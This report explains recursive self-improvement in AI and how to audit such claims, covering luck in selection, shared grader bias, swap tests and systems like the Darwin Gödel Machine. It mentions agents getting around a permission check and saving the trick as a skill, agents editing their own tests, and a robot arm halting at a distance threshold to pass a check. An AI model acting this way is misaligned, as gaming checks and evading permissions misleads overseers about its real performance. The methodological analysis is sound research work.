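# Self-improving AI systems and AGI integration patterns: what has been demonstrated and what remains speculative

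## What counts as a self-improving AI system

A self-improving AI system is one that helps produce a better version of itself or of its own work. Statisticians and computer scientists have discussed such systems since the 1960s, but for most of that time they had no working example. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now revise their own drafts, learn from text they wrote, edit the software around them, and do some of the research that leads to the next model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on this work from 2024 to 2026. About three quarters were from 2026, though the search favoured recent papers.

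Chen and colleagues complain that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) hides large differences in ambition. Their definition of self-improvement requires a system to get better according to some evaluator, which might be a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another model. Much of the argument over what AI systems have achieved depends on which evaluator someone had in mind and whether the system could alter it.

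### One turn of the loop

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Everything around the model (the prompts, tools, memory and the code that connects them) is the scaffold, which many authors call the harness. Changing the weights requires more training, but an agent can change the scaffold in seconds by editing text files.

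The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, on Philipp Schmid's site, describes a small case. The Chinese model Kimi K3 passed 69 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems with automatic checks. An agent then worked on the scaffold for 17 hours, using about $50 of computing. In each round, the agent looked at failed runs and proposed a change to one part of the scaffold. The changed system then attempted the tasks, and the change was kept for the next round only if it helped. At the end Kimi K3 passed 79 tasks, mostly because the new scaffold was better at retrying, detecting when the model was repeating itself, and handling running processes.

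The agent that proposes the edits is the improver, the automatic checks are the evaluator, and the scores the improver receives while still choosing between edits are the development signal. An improver that tries enough edits against the same 89 tasks will find some that help on those tasks and few others. An audit guards against this by measuring the result on tasks, and with a grader, that played no part in choosing the edits. HarnessOpt-Bench, another benchmark in the same post, includes an audit. An agent edits its scaffold using development feedback, and a separate system then tests the result on hidden tasks. Across 111 runs with five models as improvers, results varied sharply by model and task. The ten extra tasks for Kimi K3 are a development score, so they don't show how the new scaffold would do on new problems.

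Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the loop as a formula. Let Aₜ be the whole system, model and scaffold together, in round t. A function P produces a candidate version, F attaches feedback to it, and R determines what survives:

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

Repeating this many times may make A much better at its tasks, but it does not necessarily make P better at producing candidates. In the Kimi K3 case, nobody showed that the edited system was better at finding the next edit.

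### Four things a loop can change

The least ambitious loops change only the current answer. A model writes a draft, criticises it and writes another, but the next task begins with the same system as before. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as improved only if something reusable changed, so saving the better draft is not enough. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. Most recent designs therefore use external feedback, such as the result of running the code.

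A second possible criterion is a change to the system's lasting state: its weights, stored memories, saved skills or scaffold code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows why persistence matters with an example of two coding agents that come across the same trick for getting around a permission check. One uses it and keeps no trace of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and applies it in later jobs, and a model trained on records of those jobs may pick up the habit too.

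Self-improving systems also differ in whether the improver itself changes. Liu and colleagues describe a program called STOP that edits its own code-improving code, and a system called Promptbreeder that evolves its task prompts together with the prompts it uses to rewrite them. A coding agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving coding agents, but a loop can produce a long run of gains with an improver that never changes. In AIDE², an automated research system, the inner research agent went through a series of accepted rewrites while the outer program proposing them stayed fixed throughout the main run.

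Finally, a self-improvement loop can also change its standard of success. Some training methods already let a model score its own outputs and learn from the scores. If the judge learns from outputs that an earlier version of it selected, its blind spots can get worse with each round while the scores keep rising. Gong and colleagues call this danger evaluator drift. An agent that can edit its own tests can raise its score even more directly. Researchers have partial remedies, such as tying a changing judge to a fixed set of known correct answers, but Liu and colleagues are right that a better internal score can't by itself show that the judging has become more reliable.

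Liu and colleagues use "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Here it means only the part that proposes them. The narrower definition helps separate better proposals from more lenient grading, which also raises scores but is not an improvement.

### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

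Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage and remarks that many people have since questioned the "unquestionably". The weak point is the step from "better" to "explosion". A machine may well design a better machine, but how much better, and how much harder will the step after that be? Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to frame the issue. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. Below one, the reaction dies out. Above one, it grows. Put "improvement" in place of "neutron" and there are three broad cases:

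- With k well below one, each gain buys a smaller gain and progress fizzles. This is what to expect if every further step in ability costs exponentially more computing.
- With k slightly above one, progress compounds at a moderate rate, much as the world economy has.
- With k far above one, Good's explosion follows.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the third case and argued for it at length, but he offered the reactor as an illustration and said he did not intend it as an argument by analogy.

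Around 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "seed AI" for a system designed from the start to understand and modify its own design. He also did much to popularise the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit him with the definition most relevant here, which is self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve as well as its ability to do its tasks. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated faster and faster while the brains doing the learning have stayed roughly the same. A seed AI would also improve the system doing the learning. He did not see this as an easy route to general intelligence, because he expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages and doubted that an unintelligent program could make itself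 intelligent.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave the idea its strictest form. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program starts with two components, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life:

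u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher works through pairs, each with a replacement program and a proof. It stops when it finds a proof that switching to the replacement now would yield higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the switch, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that the current rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and utility function the machine began with.

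Schmidhuber acknowledged that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, even if the improvement is real. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the kind the machine uses, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements without a proof. With limited time and memory, the machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

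For an agent built on a language model, nobody even knows how to write down the axioms the theorem would need. They would have to describe how billions of weights respond to any prompt, and what users, websites and other people's code do in return. Running the changed agent on a hundred tasks and counting the successes takes only an afternoon. Zhang and colleagues describe the field as having given up proof for statistical estimates. They also prove a result that helps justify this choice, which is that no general procedure can determine, for every possible self-modification, whether it is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

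A test covers only the tasks it includes, while a valid proof from true axioms covers every situation those axioms describe. An edit that gets a lucky run or exploits a bug in the scorer can pass a test as easily as a real improvement, so systems that rely on tests need an audit.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means in 2026

People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in different ways, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, sorted into three groups. Some writers and executives say RSI is happening whenever a model's abilities help produce better models. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and a third group reserves it for a fully autonomous process. METR's researchers decided to avoid it as a technical term.

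The AI company Anthropic belongs to the last group. Its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the name for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that "we are not there yet". When Anthropic had agents carry out an open-ended research project from start to finish, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the improvement process feeds back into itself, whichever model does the work at a given stage. The word therefore applies even when one model builds a different one.

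The 2026 surveys cover the design of individual systems and disagree about what counts as self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues have the loosest test. A system qualifies if it modifies itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the modified version for later tasks and later modifications. Liu and colleagues require the changes to affect the mechanism that produces further changes. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is based on the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI) changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey are about the bounded kind.

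Economists focus instead on the overall pace of progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology, since people have always used tools to make better tools. They prefer to consider self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to keep AI progress speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs don't grow.

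Either this condition or Anthropic's could hold without the other. A laboratory might hand all of its research to AI and still see progress slow down, because good ideas became harder to find or experiments had to wait for scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" for the same reason. Progress could also keep accelerating while human researchers remained essential, provided their number didn't have to grow.

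Hyperagents, a self-modifying system that several of these authors discuss, meets some of these definitions and not others. It contains an agent that does tasks and a "meta-agent" that writes new versions of the task agent, and it can edit the code of both. It easily passes Zhou and colleagues' test, and it meets Liu and colleagues' requirement if later rounds actually run the revised meta-agent. But it can't edit the code that scores each version, which makes it bounded in Chen and colleagues' division. *Recursive Self-Improvement* says it comes close to qualifying as recursive but falls short, because that paper also requires a system to raise its own standard for success without learning to game it. It falls well outside Anthropic's definition because it rewrites a scaffold and trains no successor model.

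So a headline that a system "achieves recursive self-improvement" could be true under one definition and false under another, even if everyone agrees on the facts. From here on, "RSI" means improvement that also makes the system better at producing further improvements. This definition is close to Yudkowsky's original one and is the most useful for judging individual systems. A system that can edit its own improvement process doesn't meet it unless the edits make that process better. Zhang and colleagues, who apply a similar standard, find that no deployed system has convincingly met it.

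### AGI integration patterns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition either. This report uses a common one, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. That is much less demanding than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which had to far surpass everyone at all intellectual work.

The phrase "AGI integration pattern" is even looser and has no agreed technical meaning, so readers may need to ask what it means in a given proposal or product description. In this report, it means a repeatable way of connecting a general or self-changing AI component to an organisation's software, data and people. The component need not be AGI, and existing agents provide many examples.

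*Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a range of self-improving agents that differ in how much of their own setup they may replace. At the cautious end, developers keep a fixed core and let the agent add skills and plugins to it. An agent program called Pi goes further, with only four built-in tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands. Everything else is an extension that the agent can write, load and start using in the same session. DeepSeek Harness, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, makes almost every part replaceable, including the model, the sandbox that confines the agent's actions, and the control loop that runs it. Each step along this range gives the agent more to improve, but also more ways to break something that other software depends on or to weaken a permission that someone set for a reason.

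## How to test a claim of self-improvement

Announcements of self-improving AI usually lead with a score showing that the final system passes more tests than the initial one. That score can be good evidence about the final system, but it doesn't show whether the loop would do as well if someone ran it again, or whether the improver got better or simply made enough attempts for something to work. To find out, a reader has to identify what the announcement claims and what determined which changes were kept, then rule out three errors that can each produce a convincing false result.

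### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate five claims that researchers make about such systems. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who surveyed 1,250 papers.)

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that often replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the initial one | An audit of both systems with equal running budgets, on tasks that played no part in any choice, by a grader that doesn't share the development judge's errors | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
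| Accumulation: gains build up over rounds | Audit scores at several rounds, always on the same audit tasks | Development scores for each round, or a single audit at the end |
| Repeatability: the loop produces gains when someone runs it again | Two or more complete runs from the same start, each with an audit, and the spread between them | Several evaluations of one finished system |
| Better improver: later versions of the improver make better changes | A swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget, followed by an audit of the results | A better final system, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
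| Compounding: the gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests in which the later improver's advantage keeps growing, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores, or a few good rounds |

A developer needs evidence only for the claims it makes, so a company that says its new agent is better than its old one needs to support only the claim in the first row. The first three claims can all be true of a loop whose improver never changes, and many useful systems work this way. RSI, in the sense used here, begins with the fourth claim.

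Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the next. A loop might produce a good final system every time even if performance falls in some rounds. An improver might get better even when scores have stopped rising because the system is already close to the top of the benchmark. Kimi K3's ten extra tasks are a development score, so they don't yet meet even the requirement in the first row.

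Testing whether gains accumulate takes more than one audit, because development scores can keep improving after the real gains have mostly stopped. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe ECG-RSI, a system that generates training data for a model that reads electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the error rate on its feedback set fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and three of the seven got worse in the last round. A single audit at the end would have shown a large, real total gain, but not that about four fifths of it came from the first round.

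Testing one finished agent five times shows how noisy the test is, but not whether the loop would produce an equally good agent on a second attempt. A whole run may depend on one lucky early proposal, so checking this requires rerunning the entire loop. Reruns are expensive when each involves training models or thousands of agent sessions, and a developer may have good reasons for doing only one run, but the claim should then be limited to that run.

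Every row needs a comparison with what the same resources would have achieved without self-improvement. One fair comparison is an unchanged improver that makes the same number of proposals. Another is best-of-N sampling, in which the original system tries each task many times and a checker picks the best attempt. The comparison also needs to specify how resources are measured, because two loops can make the same number of proposals while one uses ten times as much computing. Human work is also a resource. In a robotics project by Jiaming Wang, people repaired the scaffold about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

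The other detail is scope, because a paper's results can all be correct and still support less than its title claims. The title of one paper, on a system called HELIX, claims the joint evolution of model and harness, but according to the paper's limitations section, no updated model was trained.

### What decides which changes stay

A loop can't reliably improve in ways its evaluator can't detect. The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues ranks evaluators by how reliable they are.

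The most reliable checks are formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a loop can run against it indefinitely without keeping a false result. The next most reliable is feedback from running the work, such as test suites, compilers, simulators and benchmarks. This feedback is reliable for whatever it covers, but a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. In Wang's robotics loop, one test counted an object as reached once the arm came within a set distance of it, and the agent learned to halt right at that limit. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds, even though the loop had unusually demanding checks, including paired trials on new scenes.

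Learned judges are weaker still. Some are reward models trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and others are language models prompted to give a grade. These judges can't reliably reward work beyond their own competence, and optimising against them tends to produce outputs that they wrongly score highly. The weakest signal is the model's assessment of its own work, such as its confidence in an answer or how often it gives the same answer twice. This signal takes almost no extra resources to collect, but it is the easiest to game.

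Chen and colleagues found that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, with the most impressive discoveries coming from loops with proof checkers or executable tests. They call this a qualitative pattern and did not measure it as a law, but they cite one directly relevant experiment, the Mirror Loop. In it, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The change in information from round to round fell by 55%, meaning that the models were mostly rewording their work. A single verification step in the third round was enough to increase the change again.

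There are at least two other reasons why the pattern might appear. First, researchers may prefer to build loops where checking is easy. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 working loops across 22 fields and graded each field by the kind of check its practical work allows. All but two of the loops were in fields where a test, a simulation or the reproduction of a published result can establish whether an answer is right. Economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy had only one loop between them, which performs the narrow task of classifying criminal charges. Yet models scored between about 68% and 81% on exam-style questions in those subjects, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Second, gains are harder to demonstrate where nobody can measure them well, so some real improvements in open-ended work may be missing from the record.

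A reader should expect less from a weak evaluator and ask for more evidence. Even a strong evaluator provides evidence only about what it checks. For example, a loop that gets better at multiple-choice science questions has shown progress on questions that someone else posed and that have known answers, which is a small part of what scientists do. Ranking evaluators also can't show whether the target was worth pursuing.

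### Luck that looks like progress

Suppose a loop measures its starting system, then tries 99 changes, none of which affects the system's true ability. The scores still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what you'd expect from a system that gets 70% of 500 independent questions right. The loop keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far.

The first change has one chance in two of beating the starting system, since both scores are draws from the same distribution. The second has to be the highest of three scores, and the chance of that is one in three. The last has to be the highest of a hundred. The expected number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

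1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

At the end, the loop holds whichever version got the luckiest of 100 scores. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent gain is

2.51 × 2 ≈ 5 points

Someone could truthfully report that the system made four successive improvements to itself and raised its score by five points, even though the system had not really improved and an unbiased audit on new tasks would show zero gain on average. The graph would also look plausible, with quick early gains and then longer and longer waits between them, because new records become rarer as the best score rises.

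The example adapts a calculation by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who offer it as a benchmark, not an upper limit. It assumes that each score's error is independent of the others. Real candidates usually face the same tasks, so easy questions raise all their scores together, and in the extreme case where the errors are identical, the loop accepts nothing. In real loops, the false gain still depends on how many candidates were scored, so a report that mentions only the accepted changes omits a number needed to estimate it. AIDE², for instance, accepted 7 of 99 rewrites. Under these assumptions, luck alone would produce at least that many acceptances in roughly one run in ten. The stronger evidence is that Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found gains on four benchmarks that were not used in selection.

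*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often live self-improvement loops accept changes that don't help. In each round, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 evaluation examples, while a separate set of 50,000 examples gave a good estimate of each accepted change's real effect. When the loop kept the best candidate whenever it beat the current program, 30 runs accepted a total of 75 changes that brought no improvement or made the program worse, nearly 20% of all accepted changes. Increasing the evaluation set to 10,000 examples reduced that number only to 71.

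Sun and colleagues trace these mistakes to three causes. Picking the best of eight candidates favours whichever was luckiest, and testing over many rounds gives chance more opportunities. The third cause is specific to reused tests: later proposals respond to earlier scores, so the candidates gradually adapt to those particular examples. Standard statistical corrections handle the first two, but they assume that nobody designed the candidates with the test data in view. (Sun and colleagues' own promotion rule, which accounts for all three, accepted no false changes.)

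The final programs in the same experiment did improve, though. With the simple rule and 2,000 examples, accuracy rose by 7.04 percentage points on the separate set, and the reused examples overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. Many of the proposals were good, so luck accounted for little of the measured gain. Luck is a greater danger when few useful changes remain, because the loop then starts to resemble the one with 99 useless proposals, but a long list of accepted changes is poor evidence of improvement in either case.

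A separate audit removes this error, but it stops being separate once someone uses its tasks to choose between checkpoints, the versions a system saves along the way, because the chosen checkpoint's score is again the highest of several noisy scores. In Athanor, an automated system for training models, 19 of 23 "best" candidates scored higher in their first evaluation than they did on average when researchers retested them. Developers can also estimate the false gain directly with a null control, in which they rerun the whole loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that can't help, and measure how much the score rises.

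### Graders that share a bias

Fresh tasks don't help if the audit's grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the loop. If that judge gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the loop will keep changes that make answers longer and more confident, whether or not they are more accurate. An audit graded by the same judge, or one with similar biases, will also score those answers higher.

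Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this with one number, λ, for how much of the development judge's bias the audit grader shares. If the grader's remaining errors average out to zero, then

audited gain = true gain + λ × (rise in the judge's bias)

Suppose a loop raises its judge's scores by 10 points through style alone. An audit grader whose errors are unrelated to style (λ = 0) will show no gain, a grader that shares half of the judge's bias will show 5 points, and the original judge (λ = 1) will show all 10. Adding more audit tasks would reduce the random error in these results but not the bias.

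Using a different company's model as the judge does not guarantee a low λ, since models can learn similar preferences from similar data. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model trained on its own verdicts raised its pass rate from 72% to 94% while its true accuracy stayed near 20%, and a panel of judges from three model families still unanimously accepted 55% of its wrong answers. To estimate λ, developers need a reference that they have reason to think is free of the bias, such as an executable check, expert labels, or a panel of specialists whose agreement they have measured. They should compare the judge with this reference on outputs produced after optimisation, because a judge that was accurate on ordinary answers may fail on answers that a loop selected because the judge rated them highly.

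This matters most for writing, advice, research plans and other open-ended work, where a reference is hardest to find. If a system's own evaluator sits on the audit panel, the developers can at least report the result with and without it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which describes a system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, reports both results for its proof-writing agent. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the agent scored 4.03, against 4.08 for a design by human engineers, so it matched but did not beat that design.

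Evaluator drift is another problem because it puts scores from round 1 and round 10 on different scales. The old and new judges should both score the same fixed set of outputs before anyone compares their scores.

### The swap test

Even a perfect audit of the final system can't show whether the improver got better. The system and its improver change together during a run, so the early and late improvers never work on the same version of the system.

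Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two states of a system, A and B, that both score zero on the benchmark. Any improver whatsoever adds 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. The run passes through A with its earlier improver and reaches B with its later one:

| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 |
| State B | 0.8 | 0.8 (observed) |

The size of a gain depends on the system being improved as well as on the improver. If one improver raises system A's score by 0.1 and a later one raises system B's by 0.8, the later improver can look eight times as effective even when the two are equally good and B was just easier to improve. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because the system is nearing the benchmark's maximum score.

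Solving the problem requires applying an improver to a system from a different point in the run, which fills in a cell off the table's diagonal. More runs of the same kind would only repeat the diagonal. In a swap test, researchers make two copies of one system, give one to the earlier improver and the other to the later one, allow both improvers the same budget, and audit the results.

The copies have to be identical in everything except the improver. Equal starting scores are not enough, as A and B show. This rule excludes some comparisons that look like swap tests. Hyperagents, for example, moved its evolved system to new tasks, but the agent that does the tasks moved together with the agent that improves it, so a better result could have come from either agent.

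Tan and colleagues ran one of the clearest swap tests so far. Their system, MetaRSI, can improve an agent by generating training data, editing its scaffold, or training the weights of its model, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A scheduler chooses which method to use next and can revise how each method proposes changes. After a complete improvement cycle, another component rewrites the scheduler. The model being improved fills all of these roles, so no stronger model supplies the ideas.

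After the first cycle, the researchers made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver worked on one copy and the rewritten improver on the other, with the same budget and the same sealed test tasks. The original improver added an average of 4.9 points across four benchmarks, and the rewritten one added 7.2. Two of the benchmarks covered programming and command-line work, and two covered science and mathematics questions. The rewritten improver did better on all four, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. These figures are averages over five independent runs.

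This is good evidence for a better improver, but only for one starting system, one model and tasks with automatic checks. The rewritten improver might have less of an advantage elsewhere, and only swap tests from other starting points could show that. In tests of STOP, the code improver that edits itself, the improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. A swap test can also fail to find a difference. Srikanth and colleagues ran one on AIDE² with three runs per improver, got final scores of 0.780 and 0.782, and reported the result as inconclusive.

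MetaRSI's later cycles also help test the fifth claim. Tan and colleagues continued both branches through a fifth cycle, and the gains accumulated but showed no sign of compounding, as the table of claims uses those terms. The branch with the updated improver gained 26.2 points in total and the other gained 20.7, but the gain per cycle shrank from 7.2 points to 1.4 with the updates and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe the outcome as compounding.

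Even that reading is tentative. The updated branch's lead per cycle fell from 2.3 points to 0.7, but the ratio of its gain to the other branch's rose from about 1.5 to 2. After the first comparison, the two branches were also no longer improving the same system, so the later cycles have the same problem as states A and B. To test for compounding, researchers would give the new and old improvers fresh copies of the same system at each stage and check whether each new improver beats its predecessor by more than the last one did.

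Researchers more often compare a full run in which the improver can change with one in which they hold it fixed. This measures how much letting the improver change helps over a whole run, which is useful for deciding whether to allow it. It can't show that a later improver is better than an earlier one at improving the same system, because the two runs soon produce different systems.

### How often researchers run these tests

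Chen, Zhu and Zheng checked how much of this evidence papers contain. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records, 106 of them from September and October 2026. They excluded surveys, pure theory and proposals that nobody had run, which left 114 studies with a working loop and some evaluation of it. In 90 of these, the authors describe their own system as RSI.

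Of the 90 studies, 90% include some evaluation beyond the development tasks, but only 60% evaluate on tasks that had no role in any selection. The rest of that 90% reuse the evaluation tasks to pick a checkpoint, count development tasks in part of the headline result, or don't explain how they separated the two. In 22% of the studies, the researchers ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results, while 73% of the studies either report a single run or don't give the number of runs. The comparison has the same budget as the loop in 37% of the studies, and 19% include a null control.

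The gap is widest for claims about the improver. Twenty-six studies claim that the improvement process itself got better, and 23 of these include some related comparison, nearly always with a favourable result. Only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Another 3 use identical starting points without stating that the budgets were equal, and 7 compare a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run.

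Some of these percentages are probably too generous. An AI assistant read the papers and proposed the codes, and for most studies no person checked each one. A human coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the AI's answers. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answer was whose, and sided with the human 174 times. In the human-checked sample, 45% of RSI studies evaluated on unused tasks and 14% had audited reruns. The tested setting fell short of what the title, abstract and introduction describe in 55%, compared with 30% in the full set.

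These lower figures are rough because the sample contains only 22 studies whose authors call their own system RSI, but sound tests of the product are still more common than repeated tests of the process. The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable because a human coder examined each comparison separately and the authors then applied a stricter rule.

The census is also limited to papers that use the phrase, and many groups work on similar loops under other names. The census team also coded 20 well-known studies, nearly all from outside the search, and found a similar pattern. Of the 8 that claimed a better improver, only STOP had a matched swap test. Papers from September onwards kept evaluation tasks separate more often than earlier ones (66% against 46%), but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

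The census counts which tests the studies report. A missing swap test doesn't mean that the improver failed to improve, so these figures can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Given these figures, though, a reader who knows only that a new paper claims a better improver should assume that nobody has tested that claim in isolation, until the methods section shows otherwise. There is also some reason to expect disappointing results when someone does test it. In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own experiments include development gains that an audit confirmed only in part or not at all, and most of the others don't report development and audit scores in a form that would reveal such a gap.

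### A checklist

1. **The claim.** Which of the five claims do the developers make, and for which tasks? Ignore any wider claim in the title.
2. **The evaluator.** What decided which changes stayed: a proof checker, executable tests, a learned judge or the model's own opinion? Could the system edit it?
3. **The audit tasks.** Did anyone use them to choose changes, settings or the final version? If so, or if the developers don't say, treat the result as a development score.
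4. **The number of attempts.** How many candidates did the loop score, and how much do scores vary by chance? After a long search, look for a null control or a promotion rule that allows for noise.
5. **The grader.** If a model marked the audit, how well does it agree with experts or executable checks on outputs from after the optimisation?
6. **The runs.** How many times did the developers run the whole loop from the start, and how far apart were the results?
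7. **The alternative.** What would the same computing and human work have achieved with a fixed improver or plain repeated sampling?
8. **The improver.** Did an earlier and a later version start from identical copies with equal budgets? For a claim of compounding, did the later version's advantage keep growing over repeated swaps?

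## Systems that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code

Many self-improving systems change the software around the model rather than its weights. People can read each edit and undo it by restoring an old file, and a benchmark run usually shows within hours whether the edit helped. Four well-known systems of this kind differ in which parts they can edit and in how much their developers know about the improver.

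| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed | How a later improver compared with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | The program that improves code | The model, the tasks and the scoring | Better with GPT-4, but not with two weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the benchmark, the rules of the archive, and the step that suggests what to build next | Only a whole-run control |
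| Hyperagents (2026) | The agent that does the tasks and the meta-agent that rewrites it | The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | Better in a new field, but no significant lead after longer runs |
| AIDE² (2026) | An inner research agent's search method, memory and prompts | Both models, the outer agent, the tasks, the budgets and the hidden scoring | Inconclusive |

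STOP, short for Self-Taught Optimizer, is the oldest of these systems. Eric Zelikman and colleagues began with a short program, the seed improver, that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the seed improver is also code, they ran it on itself, scoring each new version by how well the programs it improved performed. GPT-4 produced versions built on standard search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, and the best of these improved other programs more than the seed did. Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

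### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP worked on small, self-contained programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applied the same idea to an agent that works on whole software projects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a deliberately simple agent, a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent's job is to change code, and its own scaffold is code, so they expected that getting better at the job would also make it better at rewriting itself. A run has 80 iterations, and each one goes through the same steps:

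1. The archive holds every agent produced so far that still works, with its score. At the start it contains only the simple agent.
2. The system draws a parent from the archive at random. The odds favour agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature. It then gets that proposal back as a programming task and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
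4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and about 50 more if it passes. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents often doesn't select the best agent. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 30. The weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent.

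Keeping weak agents means spending time and money on versions that may never lead to better ones, but it helped in at least one run. The best agent had two ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which has shorter exercises in several programming languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but below the best closed agents. On Polyglot the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The useful edits were ones a human engineer might have tried. They let the agent view a file by line numbers, replace a single string without rewriting the whole file, and make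 several attempts at a task, with a second model choosing the best.

These are development scores, because the run used the same tasks to select which agents became parents. The full Polyglot benchmark is closer to an independent test, since the run had never used most of its tasks. On it, the first agent solved 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. That gain of 16.5 points is still substantial, but about a third smaller than the 24-point gain in development.

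The researchers also ran two controls. In the first, the original simple agent did all the editing, and scores rose at first, then levelled off. In the second, which had no archive, each new agent replaced the last one as long as it could still edit code, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. The full DGM beat both controls on both benchmarks.

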